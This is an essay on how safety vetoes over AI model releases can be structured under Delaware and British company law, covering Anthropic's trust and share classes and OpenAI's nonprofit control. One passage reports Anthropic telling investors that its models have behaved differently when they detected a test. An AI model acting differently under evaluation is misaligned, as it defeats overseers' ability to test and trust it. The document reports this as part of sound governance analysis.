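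A panel that blocks a model for failing a safety test is using its veto for the reason the company granted it, and should be legally safe even if the test turns out to have been too strict. The legal risk would be much higher if a panel member advised a rival laboratory and the panel kept asking for technical documents while delaying its decision. In those circumstances, Musk's conflict of interest after OpenAI's founding could have become a legal problem as well as a practical one. Weinstein and colleagues advise veto holders to record their reasons. A contract could also set a deadline for each decision and bar panel members with a stake in a competitor.

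They also recommend holding a veto directly instead of exercising it through a director, because a director must serve the company and all its shareholders. In another recent case, *Guilbeau v. Footprint*, holders of a class of preferred stock complained that the director they had chosen voted to reduce their rights. Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2026) explains that the court rejected their claim that he had to protect them. Similarly, a safety organisation could talk to a director it had chosen but could not order that director to vote against a release.

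### When a veto holder becomes a controller

A veto could also turn its holder into a controlling shareholder, with duties to the other shareholders. In 2018 Laster held an investor in Basho Technologies, a software company, liable as a controller after it used contractual blocking rights to cut off other funding and push through its own deal. One view is that an investor who uses a right it paid for is only getting what it bargained for. The other is that, whatever the contract calls the arrangement, an investor controls a company that has no cash and is allowed to raise money only from that investor.

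Delaware's 2025 amendments narrowed the argument by defining a controller in the statute. A panel that could only block releases would not meet the definition, because it would have no power to elect directors and hardly any general votes. An outsider with a contractual right to fill most of the board seats would meet it, as Mayer Brown points out, at least for deals between itself and the company. Adding board seats to a veto may therefore strengthen the outsider but also give it duties to the investors it is supposed to restrain.

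### Agreeing in advance not to sue

A company that gives a panel a veto might also want its investors to promise not to sue when the panel uses it. In *New Enterprise Associates v. Rich*, venture capital funds had put almost $39 million into Fugue, a software startup. In 2021 the company needed cash, and a new group of investors supplied about $8 million on harsh terms. The original funds promised to go along with a future sale that met eight criteria, and not to sue over it even for breach of fiduciary duty. But they did sue when Fugue was sold for $120 million.

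Laster (2023), in *New Enterprise Associates 14, L.P. v. Rich*, held that a promise not to sue for breach of fiduciary duty can be valid. The promise in that case was clear and covered one specific kind of transaction, and the funds that made it were sophisticated investors who could have refused. But it could not protect anyone who had harmed the funds intentionally, so he let the case go ahead. He added that a broad promise of this kind would be a "non-starter", and that even a narrow one would probably be unreasonable for ordinary retail investors.

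A private AI company with a dozen venture capital backers could use this ruling by having each backer promise not to sue if the directors obeyed the panel and held back a model that had failed a specified test. Alphabet could hardly get the same promise from all of its public shareholders, and a court would probably not enforce it against the small shareholders.

Laster also describes a way to adjust directors' duties that binds every shareholder. A charter can state the company's purpose, and directors must then pursue only that purpose. If the purpose were to develop AI only with independent safety approval, directors who waited for that approval would be doing what shareholders had agreed to.

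### Five ways to set up the same panel

In this example, a listed Delaware company wholly owns a Delaware subsidiary that builds its AI models. The parent's directors want an independent five-person panel to be able to block the release of any model that fails a set of hacking tests. They believe this will win customers' trust and reduce the risk of a ruinous accident, so they have a proper business reason. The table shows five ways to give the panel this power.

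| Route | Who must approve | Who could undo it | What a suing shareholder would argue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clause in the parent's charter | The parent's board, then a majority of shareholder votes | The same board and shareholders, unless the charter requires a larger majority | The clause conflicts with a mandatory rule, or the directors misled the voters |
| Special-class share in the parent | The board alone if the charter already lets it create new classes of shares; otherwise shareholders too | The company, but only with the shareholder's consent if the terms are well drafted | The directors issued the share to protect their own positions, or received too little for it |
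| Stockholder agreement | The parent's board and the shareholder who signs | The board and that shareholder together, unless the panel must also agree | The directors signed disloyally, or the contract conflicts with the charter |
| Clause in the subsidiary's constitution | The subsidiary's board and the parent | The parent alone | The parent's directors gave away control of its most important asset |
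| Licence contract | The boards of the companies involved, and perhaps the parent's shareholders | Both sides together, or either side when the term ends | The price was unfair, or the licence is really a governance arrangement |

A clause in the parent's charter is the hardest to attack in court because section 141(a) expressly allows it. At Alphabet, Page and Brin have enough votes to approve such a clause once the board has recommended it, and would have enough to repeal it later. The clause would need careful wording because, under section 141(a), people who are given the board's powers by a charter also take on the duties that go with them. A panel that made release decisions in the board's place might therefore owe loyalty to shareholders. The drafters could instead forbid the company to release a model, or to let its subsidiary release it, until the panel has certified the model. Charters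 may depend on facts outside the document, as Laster notes in *N-able*, and a panel's certificate is arguably such a fact.

A special-class share is harder to take back. The parent could issue a single golden share to a trust or charity that acts on the panel's instructions. Many charters already authorise the board to create preferred stock on terms it chooses, and in *Moelis* Laster suggests this as a lawful way to grant most of the founder's vetoes. The terms become part of the charter without a further vote. Anthropic's Class T share is an example, though its holder elects directors. Under Delaware law, a charter amendment that would damage the rights of one class generally needs that class's approval, so the parent could not remove the golden share's powers by amendment alone, but it might remove them by merging with another company. Laster cites two old Delaware Supreme Court cases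 on this point. In the first, the court refused to let a company cancel preferred shareholders' unpaid dividends by amending its charter, and in the second it allowed a company to do so through a merger. The golden share would therefore need a vote on mergers as well.

Judges would be more sceptical of a golden share if the board created it during a takeover fight, because the directors might be trying to protect their own jobs. A listed company must also check its stock exchange's rules, which restrict new shares that reduce the voting rights of existing public shareholders.

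The stockholder agreement is the quickest route, because section 122(18) lets the board sign it without a shareholder vote. Its strength depends on which shareholder signs. If Alphabet's founders signed, they could agree with the board to cancel the panel the first time it blocked something they wanted. A foundation with a long-term stake would be a better choice, provided the contract restricted it from selling its shares. The contract should also say what happens to the veto if the foundation does sell, because vetoes in such agreements often end when the holder's stake falls below a set level.

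The parent could remove a clause in the subsidiary's constitution whenever it wanted. The panel would be safer if it held a special share in the subsidiary, but the parent would also have to promise not to develop the models elsewhere. Delaware has another option for close corporations, which have few shareholders and do not sell stock to the public. FindLaw's *Delaware Code Title 8. Corporations § 350* lets holders of a majority of the votes agree to restrict the board, even in a contract with someone who owns no shares. The shareholders who sign take on the directors' liability for the board's decisions to the extent that the agreement controls them. A parent could therefore sign directly with the panel and would be bound for as long as the contract lasted.

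A shareholder of the parent company would struggle to attack the clause in the subsidiary's constitution. The charter would satisfy section 141(a), and the parent's directors could show that they remained free to repeal the clause. The shareholder's case would get stronger the more firmly the directors gave up that freedom.

In the licence contract, an independent foundation would own something the parent needs, such as the rights to a model, and license it on condition that the panel approves each release. This resembles the global interest company that DeepMind's founders wanted. If the parent had to transfer nearly all of its assets to the foundation, its shareholders would have to vote on the transfer. A licence with a real price and a fixed term is much like the supply agreements that Laster regarded as ordinary commerce. A permanent licence that carried a token fee and mainly served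 to limit the board would look more like the Moelis agreement. The parent could also avoid the veto in practice by training a new model that the licence did not cover.

If a parent sincerely wanted the panel to last, the best choice would probably be a golden share in the parent itself, combined with a stockholder agreement that set out the tests, deadlines and access to information. It would also be the hardest option to get an owner to accept, because it would last.

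### A British laboratory

British law is more permissive about contracts that bind directors. Section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 requires directors to exercise independent judgement, but they do not breach this duty by acting in a way the company's constitution authorises. They also do not breach it by following an agreement, properly made by the company, that "restricts the future exercise of discretion by its directors", even if the other party owns no shares.

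The rule reflects earlier cases, including one about Fulham Football Club. Its directors promised not to oppose a property developer's plans for the club's ground, in return for large payments to the club. They later wanted to go back on the promise, but the Court of Appeal held them to it because they had made it in good faith for the club's benefit.

The reported 2014 agreement that gave an ethics board control of DeepMind's AGI technology could have been lawful. If DeepMind's directors had believed signing it would promote the company's success, they could have followed the ethics board's decisions without breaching section 173. They would still have had to comply with their other duties, including the one in section 172.

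A sole shareholder can remove a veto from a company's articles in Britain too. The articles are the main part of a company's constitution. Changing them usually takes a 75 per cent vote, though they can set stricter conditions for particular clauses. But the Companies Act lets the members change even these clauses if they all agree, and in a wholly owned company the parent is the only member. A panel's veto in DeepMind's articles could therefore survive Alphabet's opposition only if someone outside Alphabet were a member of DeepMind.

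## How much power does Anthropic's trust have now that the company is listed?

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose and remove four of the company's seven directors. No outsider is known to have that much power over AI research at Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta or Amazon. But the trustees have no known right to stop a model themselves. Since Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026, its seven founders have also controlled almost every shareholder vote except the trust's own. The trustees have appointed directors and given advice, but there is no public record of them overruling the company's managers.

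### The design of 2023

Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, two years after writing an earlier version into its first investment documents. The company expected AI to do very great harm to outsiders. Because Anthropic was a public benefit corporation, its directors could consider those people's interests, but only shareholders could elect, remove or sue the directors. Anthropic therefore created the trust as a shareholder with no interest in profit.

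The trust is a purpose trust, a legal form in which trustees pursue a stated goal instead of looking after named beneficiaries. Its goal is the public benefit named in Anthropic's charter. It has five seats, and its rules are meant to keep trustees free of any financial interest in the company. Anthropic's board picked the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors, but they must first consult the company's directors and chief executive.

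The trustees' power comes from a special class of shares, Class T. According to Morley and colleagues, these shares first entitled the trustees to elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised them a majority of the board within four years. It called the trust an experiment and wanted time to correct mistakes before the stakes rose.

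The trustees also gained a broad right to ask for information and resources. Anthropic can refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' secrets or to avoid a clearly unreasonable expense. The review board that DeepMind's founders obtained from Google had no known right like this. But most of the trustees have demanding jobs elsewhere, so they still depend on someone at Anthropic to tell them what to ask about.

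Shareholders could change the arrangement with the trustees' agreement, and so could the directors until the trustees gained their majority. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could also change the trust or its powers without the trustees' consent, and the required supermajority was to grow as the trust became more powerful. The law professor Fried (2026) and a co-author call this override a "kill switch" for investors and think it may exist because installing mission guardians is dangerous. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, counts only three for-profit companies that have ever had mission guardians able to override investors.

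It was hard to judge from outside how well the trust was protected from Anthropic's other shareholders. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), loops, a user of the forum LessWrong, examined the charter in force just before the flotation and found nothing in it that would let those shareholders override the trust, so any such power must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published by early October.

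### Five classes of shares

Anthropic rearranged its voting rights for the listing. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, describes five classes of shares. Two of them, Class F and Class T, have one share each.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | General matters, with one vote per share and at most 49.9% of the total | Yes |
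| F | A company owned by the seven founders | General matters, with 50.1% of the total, including the election of three directors | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |

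The founders have far more votes than their financial stake would give them. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that each founder also owns about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5 per cent of the company, which would put the founders' combined stake at roughly a tenth. Issuing more shares cannot dilute their 50.1 per cent of the votes, and a founder could give away 98 per cent of his or her shares and still have a say in how the Class F share is voted.

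If most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, the Class F share's votes are split in the same proportions as those of Class A shareholders. The Class F share disappears once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained at the company for 90 days, whereas the trust's share has no expiry date. After the Class F share disappears, the board will divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which makes a hostile takeover slower, according to *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL News.

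Outside investors have less power than they did in 2023, when Anthropic created a board seat for its more recent investors to fill. The trust and the founders' company now elect every director between them (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*). Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any shareholder vote.

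The founders' share also changes what the trust is useful for. In 2023 its main purpose was to stop investors from pushing the company towards profit at the public's expense. The founders can now resist most of that pressure themselves, so the trust matters most if the founders take too much risk.

### If they disagree about a director

The founders' share carries no vote on the trustees' four seats, so the trustees could normally appoint a strict safety researcher to one of them even if the founders objected. The founders could give one of the other three seats to an executive the trustees distrusted.

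A dispute about Dario Amodei would be more complicated because he is both a director and the chief executive. Before the flotation, he held a seat filled by ordinary shareholders. If he now holds one of the founders' three seats, the trustees cannot remove him from the board, but their four directors could vote to dismiss him as chief executive. He and the other founders would still hold most of the general votes, but they could not reinstate him without a majority of the board.

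Employees may make the final decision on some directors. Under the prospectus, a board committee can let employees vote on whether to choose or remove a "designated" director. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The founders cannot do this alone because they hold no Class E shares, and the committee must first call a vote. The rule would seriously threaten the trustees if the founders controlled the committee, but would pose little threat if directors loyal to the trustees did.

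An employee vote could be good or bad for safety. Anthropic's researchers know its models better than the trustees do, and many joined because they worry about AI. But technology companies usually pay employees partly in shares, so the researchers may gain financially from a launch, whereas the trustees are supposed to have no money at stake. Employees might also hesitate to vote against a chief executive who decides what they work on.

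### If they disagree about a release

Suppose Amodei plans a Monday release of the model that might help an amateur break into a hospital's computers, but the trustees think it is too dangerous. They cannot forbid the release themselves. According to Popular AI, Anthropic says in the prospectus that the trust has no authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The trustees would have to work through the board.

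It is unclear whether the board would have to vote on a powerful but potentially dangerous model. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, asked Kevin Frazier, a law academic at the University of Texas, who makes that decision. Frazier did not think he had seen an explicit requirement in the prospectus to leave it to the board. The board could still take up the matter, because managers work under its direction, but the directors would have to find out about the problem in time.

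If all seven seats were filled and the founders' three directors favoured the release, all four of the trust's directors would have to vote against it to stop the launch. If one of the four thought the safeguards were good enough, the release would go ahead by four votes to three. The trustees could argue with that director or replace him or her, but the replacement might arrive after the launch.

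An empty seat would greatly weaken the trustees' position. With only three trust-elected directors, the vote could split three to three. Under the charter in force in early October, the chief executive breaks a tie if he is a director and has no conflict of interest. If that rule still applies after the flotation, Amodei could release the model over the objections of every director the trust had chosen. A conflict of interest might disqualify him, but wanting his company to succeed is very unlikely to count as one.

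It would be easier for the trustees if a founder were worried too. The five founders other than the Amodei siblings also share control of the Class F share, and the founders need not vote together on the board. But since the founders already control the other general votes, the trustees' main advantage is that they can form a majority without any founder.

### Does the trust have a veto?

Four days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, the Wall Street Journal reported that the trust could fill the board and block important decisions, under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) carries the report in German. If the trust could block a model's release, it would have a veto of the kind DeepMind never obtained, but the documents made public so far do not support the view that it can.

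In 2023, Anthropic said the Class T shares came with "protective provisions" that required it to give the trust advance notice of actions that could significantly change the company or its business. It did not mention a veto, although investors' protective provisions often give them one. As loops reads the later charter, the company must also notify the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model or before a majority of its shares change hands.

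The trustees seem to have had one real veto, over changes to their own shares. Before the company listed, the charter allowed Class T shares to be converted into ordinary shares only with the trust's consent and a supermajority of several other classes. This protects the trustees' seats on the board but gives them no say over training or releasing a model.

Advance notice is still useful because if Anthropic planned to hand a dangerous model to another company, the trustees could alert their directors, who could vote to stop the transfer. This would work only if the notice came early enough and enough directors agreed. The Journal may have meant this indirect route, or it may have known of a consent right in an agreement that remains private. The trust agreement was still secret when the Journal published, as was a separate voting agreement that might affect which directors the trust appoints.

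### What the trust's directors owe

The four directors, like the founders' three directors, owe the balancing duty of directors of a public benefit corporation. They are therefore not the trustees' delegates and could vote for a release that the trustees opposed. Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, cites a July 2026 decision, *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*, in which a Delaware court confirmed that duty.

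These directors differ from the others because the trustees decide whether they keep their seats. Gadinis explains that this largely shields them from the market. If they delayed a profitable model and the share price fell, investors could not vote them out, but the trustees could replace them for being too eager to release it.

Making the trustees themselves act would be much harder. Under the trust's original design, only Anthropic and groups of shareholders who had held a large enough stake for long enough could sue to enforce its terms. A hospital or a campaign group could not sue the trustees for leaving a board seat empty or ignoring a dangerous model. The trustees probably could not sue the directors over how they balanced the different interests either, because a single share with no economic rights is unlikely to meet Delaware's minimum holding for such a suit.

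The trust controls Anthropic's board, which makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules and exempts it from some governance requirements. Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. The trust's power has therefore helped to give a founder more influence over who sits on the board. However, the board's safety and risk committee consists of two people the trust is believed to have appointed: Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. This committee's duty is clearer than at Alphabet, where no board committee has AI in its written remit.

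### What Anthropic told investors

The prospectus opens with a letter in which the founders say that Anthropic held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". This statement helps the company commercially, and also legally, because shareholders who complain about a future delay will find it difficult to argue that they weren't warned.

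Gadinis thinks caution is also part of Anthropic's business, because banks, insurers and drug companies pay for a model they can trust. If so, safety will often be profitable. But Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told the Associated Press that "the real test emerges if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly". Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), which carries the agency's report, say that Anthropic has left itself a lot of freedom to decide how to measure that benefit.

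Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks it plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. He also notes that Anthropic's main business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. Whether and how fast to build such self-improving systems may be the most important safety decision Anthropic faces. It is also a matter of strategy, over which the trust has no direct authority.

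Anthropic was more candid about the limits of its monitoring. According to Gadinis, it warned investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that it does not monitor all the ways people use them. It also said it may lose sight of its own processes as its AI, Claude, writes most of its code. These problems weaken the trust, because directors cannot vote on a danger the company has not noticed. Outside evaluators such as METR, which reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, may notice some of what the company misses, but they cannot make the board act.

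### Appointments and empty seats

The trust's best-documented use of its power is choosing directors. In April 2026 it appointed Narasimhan, which gave it four of the seven seats. The majority lasted about five weeks, until Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned in May, presumably because of a conflict of interest. His seat was still empty in early October, weeks before the flotation.

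This is the most worrying part of the trust's record, because the trustees had the power to fill the seat themselves. During those months their appointees held only three of the six board seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees may have had good reasons for waiting. Few people combine independence, technical knowledge and experience of running a very large company, and Anthropic itself took a year to find the first trustees. But the trust exists to hold a majority in an emergency, so it should treat losing that majority as urgent.

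The trust has also had trouble filling its own seats. In August, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. In October, Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs had filled one of two vacancies, leaving the other open. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar acted improperly, but trustees who might later want a job at the company have a reason not to annoy its managers. Requiring a gap of a few years between the two roles would reduce the problem.

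Of the first five trustees, only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, was still serving in October. Shah runs a global health organisation. The other trustees at that time were Stubbs; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; and Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. All four are experienced and would be hard to intimidate, but none made their name in AI safety, and Paul Christiano, who founded a research centre in that field, has left. This supports Mowshowitz's description of the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

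Anthropic says the trust also advises the board and the company's leaders on the benefits and risks of AI. The trustees may have changed important decisions this way without outsiders knowing. If so, they did it by persuasion, as an advisory board does, though their advice presumably carries more weight because they can replace directors.

### The pause commitment and the open letter

Anthropic weakened one of its main safety promises in February 2026. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied the company's precautions to the abilities of its models. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article, quotes the policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the models' abilities advanced faster than the safeguards. According to a critic cited in the article, employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds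 them to a mast", like Ulysses facing the sirens.

In February, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. Under the new version, it would pause only if it was leading the race and the risk of catastrophe was material. The company argued that stricter measures required the whole industry to take part. That argument has some merit, but a company that is slightly behind can now justify continuing because another is ahead, and each of its rivals can do the same.

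An earlier version of the policy required the board to consult the trust before changing it, so the trustees may well have discussed the February decision, but no known public account records their advice. They did not have a majority of the board at the time. They gained one in April but did not use it to restore the commitment, and they may have agreed with the change.

On 18 November, the day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company", according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and its organisers also point to the February decision. By 24 November they had counted more than 1,000 signatures. The signers included both safety researchers and people who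 want AI to develop faster, so they probably disagree about what Anthropic should do instead. The trust is not known to have responded publicly. The trustees may have chosen to raise such criticisms in private, but outsiders cannot tell whether they did.

### The delay of November 2026

Eleven days after the flotation, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, would start at least six weeks late, in January, so that the company could improve its security and its methods for keeping models under control. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

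The delay is good evidence that a listed AI company can put caution ahead of speed. As a PBC, Anthropic could openly cite the public's interest, and the founders had the votes to defeat any shareholder resolution against the decision. An unhappy investor could only sell or sue. The listing made it easier to sue, because it cut the minimum stake for a lawsuit over the balancing duty from about $30 billion, at the valuation Reuters expected, to $2 million. But the directors would have a strong defence.

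The decision also cost Anthropic fairly little. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, and its existing models can keep earning money while the next one is delayed. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The extra security work may be more valuable than that delay, though its value is difficult to measure.

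There is no public evidence that the trust played a role in the delay. Its directors may have asked for the delay, approved it or merely heard about it. Because Amodei wanted the delay, the episode does not show whether the trustees could impose a delay on founders who did not want one. It is evidence against Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, in which Anthropic would slow down only together with the rest of the industry, but six weeks is a small exception.

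### The critics and the company's answer

Much of the criticism concerns how few people the arrangement depends on. Frazier calls it "one of the most interesting corporate governance experiments we've seen", but also "a gamble of sorts" on the character of five trustees. The founders helped select the first trustees, which may have preserved the company's mission or made the trust less independent. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run Anthropic as long as they keep their special share, and the trust to take over only after enough of them have left.

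That is probably right as a prediction, but it understates the trust's legal power. The founders' share does not let them elect or remove the trust's directors, and four directors could dismiss a founder as chief executive at any time. They are unlikely to try unless the danger is obvious, because the company depends heavily on its founders and its staff might side with them.

In the podcast *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure*, Frazier (2026) and Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor who studies unequal voting rights, discuss what would make a safety commitment last when it conflicts sharply with profit. The February decision is a reason to doubt written policies that managers can revise. The trust's right to fill board seats is harder to take away, but it only lets the trust choose the people who will make the decisions.

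Anthropic declined to comment when Reuters asked about the new structure. In the prospectus, it describes its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and says that some of its provisions are meant to preserve flexibility if circumstances change. In 2023 it said it expected the board to make the most consequential decisions and the trustees to deal with extreme, long-range risks, such as catastrophic misuse or the theft of a model by a hostile state. For example, the trustees could choose directors who would reward managers for careful testing instead of for reaching the market first. Anthropic never promised that the trust would approve individual models.

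This is a reasonable division of labour if the trustees pay close attention and keep their board seats filled. Anthropic could make that easier to check by publishing the full trust agreement and a short annual account of when the trustees received notice of major decisions and what they advised. It could also require a board vote before any release that its safety staff oppose, and the founders would lose little by agreeing to this unless they expected to be outvoted.

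## Did OpenAI's nonprofit board control the company it owned?

OpenAI's nonprofit board had full legal control of the company, and in November 2023 it used that control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days it agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. Anthropic's trustees have never confronted their company's managers in this way, so OpenAI offers the best evidence of what happens when directors with no duty to investors do so. OpenAI restructured in October 2025. A committee of the nonprofit's board can now halt the release of a model, and two state attorneys general can hold the company to its promises about governance.

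### The capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders needed far more money for computing power than donors were giving, so they created a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit.

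The new company was a limited partnership, and later a limited liability company, rather than a corporation. Delaware law lets the founding agreement of either kind of company remove fiduciary duties to investors, while a corporation's charter can remove few of them. OpenAI warned investors that it had no obligation to make a profit and that they should view their investment "in the spirit of a donation". The nonprofit's directors owed their duties to the mission, chose their own successors, and could replace the company's managers. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion by 2023 but had no seat on the board.

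On paper, the nonprofit's control over OpenAI's company was stronger than anything DeepMind's founders had asked Google for. Investors had no vote on who ran the company, and no shareholder could overrule the nonprofit.

### Five days in November

The nonprofit's board had nine members at the start of 2023. Three left during the year, including Reid Hoffman, who had once pledged $1 billion towards DeepMind's independence. That left six members, so four votes were enough for a majority. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman (the company's president) and Ilya Sutskever (its chief scientist). The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outsiders.

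On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman, removed him from the board, and removed Brockman as chair. They publicly accused Altman of not being "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did.

Toner gave examples in a podcast interview the following May. She said the directors had learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had launched, and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. These were serious complaints, because a part-time board depends on the chief executive for most of what it knows. But employees had not heard them in November, when they had to decide whose side to take.

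Brockman resigned within hours. Over the weekend, investors pressed for Altman's return, and some reportedly considered suing. On Monday Microsoft offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to join them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the directors resigned. Sutskever signed it and apologised for his part in the dismissal. Many employees were also about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the deal looked unlikely to go ahead without Altman.

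Late on Tuesday the board agreed to reinstate Sam Altman as chief executive. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers joined.

### What failed

The board's legal powers worked. It had the votes, no court overturned the dismissal, and the investors had little to sue over because they had accepted that the mission came first. The directors could lawfully have refused to back down, even if nearly every employee had left. The New York Times reported that Toner told executives the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Many of the executives were appalled, but a nonprofit created to protect humanity can in principle close a business that endangers humanity.

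The board had much less power in practice than in law, because OpenAI's value lay mostly in researchers who could leave and computers that belonged to Microsoft. Microsoft also had a licence to OpenAI's existing technology. If the staff had moved to Microsoft, much the same research would have continued inside an ordinary listed company, outside the nonprofit's control. Insisting on Sam Altman's dismissal might therefore have harmed the mission more than reversing it.

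The directors also made the job harder for themselves. They could have prepared a detailed explanation, lined up a successor the staff respected, and spoken to Microsoft first. Each step would have risked warning Altman, and none would have removed the employees' financial interest in his return. Still, the staff might have accepted the decision more readily if they had known the reasons for it.

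The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and its lawyers examined more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings, but not the full report. The lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion when it fired Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". They attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. They also found that the directors had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond. Altman then rejoined the board.

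The dismissal therefore tested whether the nonprofit could replace a chief executive, and only indirectly whether it could stop dangerous research. A dispute over one unsafe model might have divided the staff more evenly. But a board that cannot remove the chief executive has little leverage in any other dispute with him.

### The restructuring of 2025

OpenAI next wanted to replace its capped-profit structure with ordinary investment, which would have no cap on returns. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began a review in October 2024, and California's, Rob Bonta, also investigated. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. Jennings's office takes some of the credit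 for the change, and OpenAI also mentioned its talks with both attorneys general when it changed the plan.

The restructuring took effect on 28 October 2025. The business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. The foundation received a stake of about 26 per cent, worth $130 billion, according to KPBS (2025). Microsoft, employees and other investors own the rest.

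The foundation's share of the profits can shrink without weakening its control. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of it bought new shares, the foundation's stake fell to about 22.3 per cent, worth roughly $190 billion, according to an audit by two advocacy groups, Not For Private Gain (2026). But the foundation chooses the PBC's directors through a special class of shares, Class N, and investors cannot dilute that right. The PBC also needs the foundation's written consent to change its mission, sell most of its assets or create other shares that vote on directors.

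California set out its terms in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which Bonta's office and OpenAI both signed. The most unusual term is a charter clause that requires the PBC's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues. Directors of a PBC normally balance several interests. In the hospital-hacking example, a three-month delay cost shareholders an expected $460 million. Another PBC's directors could weigh that loss against the danger to patients, but OpenAI's may not consider it. The memorandum describes the clause as consistent with section 141(a), the Delaware rule that lets a charter limit a board's freedom.

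A director who wanted to release the model could still cite the mission, arguing, for example, that revenue pays for safety research or that a less careful rival might take the customers. OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions it classes as matters of "safety and security", so outsiders cannot tell how often the rule applies.

Under the memorandum, the foundation's board can also give up its control by surrendering the Class N shares. Nine of the foundation's ten directors also sit on the PBC's board. OpenAI plans to list its shares in 2027 or sooner. Anthropic rewrote its share classes for its listing, and investors may press OpenAI to do the same.

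### A committee that can halt a release

The foundation's Safety and Security Committee comes closer to holding a veto than any other body in this field. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with Altman as a member. That September, it reorganised the committee without him, under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The committee reviews how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk limits. The PBC also agreed to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. Because the foundation is a shareholder, Delaware's 2024 law on stockholder agreements should support such a contract.

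If Altman planned to release the hospital-hacking model, the committee could therefore stop him without winning a vote on the PBC's board. Anthropic's trustees could stop such a release only if all four of their directors voted together.

The committee is less independent than these powers suggest. As of September 2026, Kolter was the only foundation director who did not sit on the PBC's board, so any other committee member was helping to run the company as well as check it. Kolter can attend the PBC's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors, but presumably cannot halt a release without the committee's support.

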